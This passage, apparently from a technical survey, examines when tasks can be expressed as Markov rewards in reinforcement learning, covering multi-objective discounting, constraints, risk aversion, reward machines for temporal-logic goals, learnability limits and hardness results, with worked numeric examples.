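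The economist John Harsanyi proved that, under the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and Pareto indifference, the overall value is a weighted sum of the separate values. The conflict appears once time passes. Suppose an agent chooses each day between play, worth 1 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work, worth 0.8 with a discount factor of 0.9. Both objectives have a weight of 1.

| Choice | Play | Work |
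|---|---|---|
| Today | 1 | 0.8 |
| Tomorrow, as judged today | 0.5 | 0.72 |
| Tomorrow, judged afresh when it comes | 1 | 0.8 |

The agent plans to play today and work from tomorrow, which is worth 8.2. But if it weighs the two objectives again each morning, it plays every day and gets 2. Pitis calls this kind of pattern the Procrastinator's Peril, and the 2022 paper connects it with procrastination in people.

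To stick to its plan, the agent has to let the weights depend on history, multiplying the weight on play by 0.5 and the weight on work by 0.9 each day. The combined reward for playing then depends on how many days have passed. The overall preference satisfies the first four of the five axioms but violates temporal indifference, because adding a day before the choice changes the preference from play to work.

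This result makes it hard to argue that the task is at fault whenever no Markov reward can express it. Each objective here satisfies all five axioms, but the standard rules for combining objectives produce a preference that does not satisfy them all. Anyone who insists on temporal indifference has to give up one of those rules or deny that different objectives can have different discount factors.

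Dynamic consistency is the most likely candidate, and Pitis discusses its limits. After ten days in the example, the weight on play relative to work has fallen to about 0.3% of its starting value. If play and work stand for two groups of people, the less patient group soon has almost no influence because of a weighting chosen on the first day. The people affected might reasonably want to renegotiate. The argument therefore shows that a rational preference can depend on history, but not that every agent should keep its original weights forever.

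### Hard limits

Constraints break different axioms. Bowling and colleagues illustrate this with an environment in which an agent moves left or right twice, and each of the four histories has two reward totals, as Bowling and colleagues list them:

| History | First total | Second total |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

The designer wants the highest possible first total, provided the expected second total is at least zero. She prefers a fair coin toss between RL and RR, with expected totals of 0.5 and 0, to LL, which breaks the limit. If each option is mixed equally with RR, the toss becomes a lottery with expected totals of 0.25 and 0.5, and LL becomes one with expected totals of 0.5 and 0. Both meet the limit, so she now prefers the lottery that includes LL. This reversal violates independence.

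Continuity fails too. The toss between RL and RR is better than a toss between LR and RR, which has totals of 0 and 0, and this in turn is better than LR alone. Continuity requires some mixture of the best and worst of these to be exactly as good as the middle one. But any mixture that includes LR has a negative second total and breaks the limit, however small the probability of LR. (The paper's own version of this example uses RR as the option that breaks the limit, although by its table RR is within it.)

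A defender of constraints might reject independence, so Bowling and colleagues turn to a weaker condition, sequential consistency, which is close to the dynamic consistency that Pitis relies on. Sequential consistency requires that the best way to continue after some history doesn't change once that history has happened. Someone violates it if they prefer $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, but after 100 days would take the $100 immediately rather than wait another day for the $110.

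With the numbers above, a constraint can violate it. Suppose a coin lands before the agent moves. On heads, the agent has to follow RR, and on tails it can choose LL or the toss between RL and RR. Before the coin lands, the best plan is to choose LL on tails, since RR on heads makes up for LL exceeding the limit. But if the coin lands tails and the designer then applies her limit only to what is left, LL is no longer allowed. Whether the agent may exceed the limit on tails therefore depends on counting what it would have done on heads.

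This is a serious objection to limits on expected totals, but it applies less to many of the limits that engineers use. For example, a company might cap the total emissions of its vans over a year. One van may then emit more because others have actually emitted less, not because of outcomes that could have happened but didn't. If the designer treats the whole fleet's year as one history, she can give every history over the cap a large penalty. Her preferences then satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, though she needs a running total of emissions to compute the reward. A limit on the expected total of a single, unrepeated episode is harder to defend.

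Some designers want absolute priority instead of a limit, so that no saving in time makes up for any increase in the risk of a collision. This violates continuity, since no mixture of a fast, safe trip and a collision would be exactly as good as a slow, safe trip, but it need not violate anything else. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) proves that preferences that satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and a version of memorylessness correspond to a list of rewards in order of priority, as in LexMax. Under this version of memorylessness, an earlier step either leaves all preferences unchanged or makes the designer indifferent between everything that follows. It can't reverse a preference, so a list of this kind doesn't help with the XOR task.

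The designer loses little by dropping continuity. It is the least intuitive of the four axioms, and in a finite environment with deterministic policies, a large enough weight on safety ranks policies the same way as giving safety absolute priority. She loses more by dropping independence, because her plans may then depend on events that never happened.

### Aversion to risk

Whether risk aversion is coherent depends on how the designer expresses it. Bowling and colleagues consider an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between a further 0 and 1. The designer scores each policy by its average total reward minus a penalty proportional to the variance of that total. If the penalty is 3 times the variance, always choosing 1 scores 1.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, so the variance is 0 and the score is 1. Because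 the best choice depends on the first reward, Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure to temporal indifference and propose adding the first reward to the state.

That fixes the agent's behaviour in this example, but the designer's variance penalty also violates independence. She scores a certain total of 1 at 1, and a fair toss between 1 and 2 at 0.75. Mixing each equally with a certain total of 2 changes the scores to 0.75 and 1.19, which reverses their order. Her preferred policy is also odd because it turns down a reward of 1 whenever the agent has already received one. The total is therefore never higher than if the agent always chose 1, and half the time it is lower.

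The same behaviour makes sense if the designer wants the total to hit a target of 1, as she might with a drug dose or a room temperature. She can assign each history a utility of −(total − 1)², which satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and violates only temporal indifference. The same applies to a designer who maximises the expected value of a concave function of the total. Both designers can keep their preferences, but they need a reward that depends on the total so far.

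### Whether goals should be lists of policies

Bowling and colleagues also doubt that a set of acceptable policies is the right way to define a goal. They start from the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If the goal is a list of policies, the agent has almost nothing left to compute, because it only has to carry out a policy on the list or restate it in another form. They prefer to define goals before anyone specifies the environment, so that the agent has to work out how to behave.

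This removes the unreached-state failure but not the XOR failure. The goal "use a different action in s1 from the one you used in s0" is about histories and lists no policies, yet it still violates temporal indifference. A designer can also use a list of acceptable policies to test a reward without wanting those policies for their own sake.

Starting from preferences over trajectories also has a drawback, and Pitis objects to it. The earlier lending program, with one applicant per episode, shows what such preferences can leave out. Treating both groups alike is a two-room task in reverse, and the only way to satisfy independence is to stop caring what the program would have done with the other applicant. Most people would question the independence axiom, or the choice to count a single application as a complete history, before they gave up equal treatment.

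Abel and Ho treat rewards as a language for goals, in which the numbers are the syntax and the preferences they stand for are the meaning. They count expressivity, the range of preferences a language can convey, as one property among several. A language can also make goals easier to combine, plan for or learn. For example, "eat out less" and "cook at home more" mean nearly the same thing, but the second is easier to plan for, because choosing one dish is simpler than thinking of all the restaurants to avoid.

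Their table of goal languages compares expressivity and computational advantages. Markov rewards have limited expressivity but support dynamic programming, the step-by-step calculation of values on which most reinforcement learning relies. Distributional methods express the same preferences as Markov rewards if the agent still maximises the average, but they can help it generalise. Temporal logic and rewards written as programs can express goals that extend over time. Satisficing, where the agent looks for an outcome that is good enough, is listed as more expressive than Markov rewards, with unknown computational advantages.

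On this view, the axioms are commitments that come with a language, and Abel and Ho leave open which ones a theory of goals should adopt. They compare the choice to logicians' decision whether to accept the law of excluded middle. The comparison fits temporal indifference well, since a designer can adopt or drop that axiom by changing what the state records. It fits transitivity less well, because a designer with cyclic preferences has no best option, and changing the language she uses to express rewards won't give her one.

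## What decides between the responses

A designer who concludes that her task is sound still has to choose a response, and two responses that work equally well in theory can give very different results in practice. The environment may differ from the one she planned for, the agent may stop learning before it reaches an optimum, or the reward she wants may take too long to compute.

### One reward for several environments

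A designer who knows only that the environment is one of several, all with the same states and actions, can still use the linear program. She writes down the constraints for each environment, using that environment's occupancy measures, and solves them together for a single reward function. Abel and colleagues prove in Proposition 4.6 that if one reward function realises the task in all of the environments, she can find it in polynomial time.

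As Theorem 4.7 showed, such a reward may not exist. The proof uses two environments with the same three states, s0, s1 and s2. From the start state s0, either action leads to s1 or s2 with equal probability, and the agent never returns to s0. After that, in the first environment, a1 keeps the agent where it is and a2 moves it between s1 and s2. In the second, these effects are swapped. The designer wants a1 in s1 and a2 in s2, and accepts either action in s0.

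In the first environment, the acceptable policies take the agent to s1 and keep it there, so a reward of 1 in s1 and −1 in s2 makes them optimal. In the second, the acceptable policies take the agent to s2 and keep it there, so the designer has to swap the two rewards. No single reward function works in both environments, because staying in s1 can't be both better and worse than staying in s2.

This proof assumes that rewards depend only on the state. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist when rewards can also depend on the action, but their example isn't one, because a reward of 1 for a1 in s1 and for a2 in s2, with 0 for everything else, makes exactly the acceptable policies optimal in both environments.

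The same approach works for any set of acceptable policies if each environment has a reward that expresses the set and every policy reaches every state in every environment. The earlier reward of 0 for permitted actions and −1 for others then works in all the environments, because it doesn't depend on the transition probabilities or discount factor. A common reward is harder to find for policy orderings. In the earlier example, where pi12 and pi21 had to rank equally, between pi11 and pi22, changing the start state ruled out a common reward, even though the reward could depend on the action. Uncertainty about the environment is therefore a bigger problem for a designer who needs policies in a particular order than for one who can list the permitted actions.

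### Blocking an action in the two-state example

Suppose a fault stops the agent from taking a1 in s0 after the designer has written her reward. Only pi21 and pi22 remain, and only pi21 does the task. With a discount factor of 0.9, the responses compare as follows:

| What the designer uses | pi21 | pi22 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reward of 1 for a1 in s0 and for a2 in s1 | 0 | 4.74 | The agent learns pi22 and fails |
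| A reward of 1 in s1 for an action that differs from the last one in s0 | 4.74 | 0 | The agent learns pi21 |
| Limits of 2 and 8 on discounted uses of a2 | 5.26 uses | 10 uses | The limits exclude pi22 but not every mixture |
| The first reward, which she revises after each round | 0 | 4.74 | The agent learns pi22, then pi21 a round later |

The designer can't repair the single-policy reward by changing its values. By the identity, any reward that ranks pi12 above pi11 also ranks pi22 above pi21. A reward for pi21 would have worked under this fault, but it fails if the agent loses a2 in s0 instead. A designer who expects one particular fault can add its constraints to her linear program, as in Proposition 4.6, and learn which policy to keep. If either action in s0 might fail, she needs a reward that ranks pi12 above pi11 and pi21 above pi22, and no Markov reward does both.

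The nearest reward keeps working after the fault only by luck. In the earlier example of the smallest change to an existing reward, the designer chose pi21 when λ was 0 and pi12 when λ was 1. Of the two resulting rewards, only the first still works after the fault. The least-squares reward leaves pi21 and pi22 tied.

With a memory, the result depends on what the memory records. The reward in the table uses the agent's last action in s0, so it adapts at once. The version that records the agent's first action also leads to pi21 if the fault is there from the start. But if the fault occurs midway through an episode that began with a1, the agent earns nothing for the forced a2 in s0 and still earns 1 for each a2 in s1, so it uses a2 in both states from then on.

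Under the limits, the discounted number of a2 uses is now 5.263 + 4.737p, where p is the probability that the agent takes a2 in s1. This stays below 8 for p up to 0.578, so the agent can fail on up to about 58% of its round trips. If the designer requires a deterministic stationary policy, only pi21 is left. A further objective can help or harm. Maximizing uses of a1 made the agent fail on 62% of its round trips before the fault, but now makes it follow pi21.

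A designer who revises the reward has to notice the failure and train the agent again. If the agent was already following pi21, the current reward still works and she doesn't need to change anything.

### Rewards for unknown environments

When the designer doesn't know the transition probabilities, even a reward that depends on the whole history may not be enough. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves this for the task of eventually reaching a goal. In the paper's example, action a1 takes the agent either to the goal or to a dead end. Action a2 takes it to a waiting state, from which it may move to the goal at each later step.

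If the agent can never leave the waiting state and a1 always succeeds, the reward has to favour a1 by some margin. If the agent instead has a tiny chance of leaving at each step and a1 occasionally fails, a2 is the better choice, because with a2 the agent is certain to reach the goal eventually. But the discounted values have hardly changed, so the reward still favours a1. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, a1 is worth 0.99 if it succeeds 99% of the time. If the chance of leaving the waiting state is 0.1% per step, a2 is worth only about 0.01.

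A designer who knew these probabilities could reward a2. The difficulty is that she must choose the reward before she knows them. One remedy is to replace discounting with the long-run average reward per step. Alur and colleagues describe a reward machine that outputs a reward of 1 at every step after the agent first reaches the goal, so a policy's average reward equals its probability of reaching the goal.

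Long-run average reward causes a different problem, because events that happen only a finite number of times don't affect it. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) gives the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. With a Markov reward, a car that visits once and then stays at its starting point has the same average as one that never leaves. A reward machine that counts visits can reward the two differently.

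Whether a reward machine can always do this depends on what it can observe. Alur and colleagues consider machines that receive only labels, such as "at the station", and the task of visiting some place infinitely often. Suppose one option leads to constant visits but carries a small risk of never visiting, while another guarantees infinitely many visits but makes them very rare. The second is better for the task, but for any such machine there is an environment where the first earns a higher average reward. Alur and colleagues left open whether a machine that also observes states and actions could succeed.

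*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves that a reward machine can express every ω-regular task as an average-reward objective. A task is ω-regular if a finite automaton can check it on an endless sequence of events, which covers everything that linear temporal logic (LTL) can express. The machine tracks the automaton's state and records every transition the agent has experienced. Once the recorded transitions contain a pattern of behaviour that the agent could continue forever while satisfying the task, the machine gives a reward of 1 for each step that follows the pattern. If the agent departs from the pattern, the rewards stop until the agent discovers a new transition. A policy whose average reward is within ε of the best also satisfies the task with a probability within ε of the best.

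This record can take a lot of memory. The petrol example has two states, two actions and three automaton states, which gives 24 conceivable transitions and 2^24, or about 17 million, possible records. The agent would encounter only a few of them. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, even without knowing their probabilities, she can use a machine with only four memory states.

### What an agent can learn from limited data

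A correct reward doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn the task in a predictable time. Researchers often ask for a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee, which means that after a number of samples fixed in advance, the agent's policy is within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that an LTL task has such a guarantee in all environments if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether the agent has satisfied it.

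The argument uses two environments that differ only in which action leads to the goal and which to a trap. In both, the chosen action has no effect with probability 1 − p. Until the agent sees a move to the goal or the trap, it can only guess which environment it is in. To keep its chance of guessing wrong to at most δ, it therefore needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) samples. For δ = 0.1, that is about 1,600 samples if p is 0.001 and 161,000 if p is 0.00001. Since the agent doesn't know p, it can't choose a number of samples in advance that is guaranteed to be enough.

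Yang and colleagues also tested existing algorithms on these environments with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed to find a near-optimal policy 90% of the time rose steeply as p fell. Alur and colleagues independently proved that there is no PAC guarantee for reaching a goal or avoiding a danger.

For the XOR task, the result means that "use different actions on the first ten round trips" has a PAC guarantee in an unknown environment, while "use different actions on every round trip, forever" does not. Discounting also gives a guarantee. With a discount factor of 0.9, everything after the first 50 steps carries about 0.5% of the total weight, so a limited number of samples is enough for the agent to learn a near-optimal policy for the reward with memory. This guarantee covers the discounted reward, so the agent may still fail later.

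An agent can still learn in the limit without a PAC guarantee. The 2024 paper's algorithm does this by solving a series of discounted problems. In round k, the discount factor is 1 − 1/k, the allowed error is 1/k, and the probability of exceeding that error is at most 1/k². These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability one, only finitely many rounds exceed their allowed error. From some round onwards, every policy the algorithm produces is optimal, but nobody can tell when it has reached that round.

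In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026) narrow the problem so that a standard average-reward algorithm converges. They require an environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other, and a task it can still achieve after any early mistake. For example, "from some point on, use different actions on every round trip" qualifies, but it wouldn't without "from some point on".

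The reward machine gives a reward of 1 whenever the automaton registers progress, and it lets the agent reset the machine's memory for a penalty. Without resets, a machine for "eventually always a, or eventually always not a" could get stuck on one option, and the agent could never try the other. The penalty must be large enough that the agent eventually stops resetting, but how large depends on the environment, which is unknown.

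Kazemi and colleagues compared this method with two earlier ones, trying 200 random combinations of settings per method in each environment. When the agents had to learn in one continuous run of ten million steps, the earlier methods failed with all the settings tried in many of the environments, while the new method succeeded with some settings in every environment. When the earlier methods could return to the start state between episodes, they also learned optimal policies, and no method was consistently faster.

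### When the agent falls short of the optimum

If training stops early, the agent's behaviour depends on how the reward ranks the policies below the best one. In the two-state example without the fault, suppose an agent acts partly at random and earns 75% of the maximum reward. Under the three-state reward with memory, the agent's value is 4.74 times the share of round trips on which it does the task, with early trips counting for more. The agent therefore does the task on 75% of round trips, weighted in the same way.

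Under the single-policy reward for pi12, an agent with the same score may succeed only 47% of the time, if it always takes a1 in s0 but takes a2 in s1 only 47% of the time. Limits give a half-trained agent even less guidance, since choosing every action at random already satisfies them.

The earlier experiment in which Abel and colleagues trained agents in the grid with the fire provides little evidence about this difference. Next to the fire, the two acceptable policies choose a safe direction and rely on the agent slipping sideways the right way to make progress, which happens on only 17.5% of steps. The agents also explored at random 20% of the time during training.

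After each episode, Abel and colleagues compared the policy the agent currently estimated to be best with the nearest acceptable policy, and counted how many actions differed in the states the agent would visit.

The task had a Markov reward, so the experiment didn't test any of the responses to an inexpressible task. The measure also favoured the linear program's reward, which Abel and colleagues had designed for those two policies, over the usual goal reward. Because they scored only the policy the agent considered best, the results don't show how often the agent walked into the fire while exploring.

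### Rewards with only a few possible values

The linear program may return any real numbers as rewards, but some designers can use only a few values. A person may have only two buttons to press, or a test may only pass or fail. Theorem 4.5 shows that finding a reward can then be NP-hard. Abel and colleagues prove this for policy orderings and rewards of 0 or 1 that depend only on the next state. They show that a method that always solved this problem quickly could also be used to solve a hard logic puzzle.

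The puzzle asks for a way to set a list of variables to true or false. Some clauses require at least one of three variables to be true, and others require at least one of three to be false. In the matching environment, the agent makes a single choice and the episode then ends in a state that gives a reward:

1. One action leads to a state called zero and another to a state called one. The designer requires the second action to beat the first, so the two states must give 0 and 1.
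2. For each variable, an action leads to a "true" state or a "false" state with equal probability. She requires its value to lie strictly between 0 and 1, so exactly one of the two states gives 1.
3. For each clause, an action leads to the "true" states of its three variables with equal probability. If the clause needs a true variable, the action must be worth more than 0. If it needs a false one, the action must be worth less than 1.

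A suitable reward exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. If the designer could use any real number, she could give 0.5 to both the "true" and "false" states of every variable and satisfy all the requirements.

This result affects rankings more than sets of acceptable policies. If every policy reaches every state, a designer who has relaxed her task to a set of acceptable policies that has a Markov reward needs only two reward values, one for permitted actions and one for forbidden ones. Even with real-valued rewards, finding the smallest change to an existing reward is NP-hard.

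### Comparisons between the responses

None of the works discussed so far tests all five responses on the same inexpressible task, and most compare versions of a single response. For example, all three methods that Kazemi and colleagues tested give the reward a memory by tracking the task with an automaton. MacGlashan and colleagues compared feedback that changes with the policy against a method that assumes a fixed reward, but ordinary rewards could probably have expressed the behaviours they taught. Early and colleagues came closest with their Key task, on which they compared two of the five responses and found that a Markov fit predicted the scores much worse than models with memory did.

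Comparing the agents by reward would be unfair, because each response uses a different scale. Without the fault, pi21 does the two-state task perfectly, yet earns 0 under the single-policy reward, 4.74 under the three-state reward with memory, and 10 under the version that records the first action. An experimenter could instead train agents to go all the way round the ring of eight cells, block clockwise moves in one cell halfway through training, and count completed circuits.
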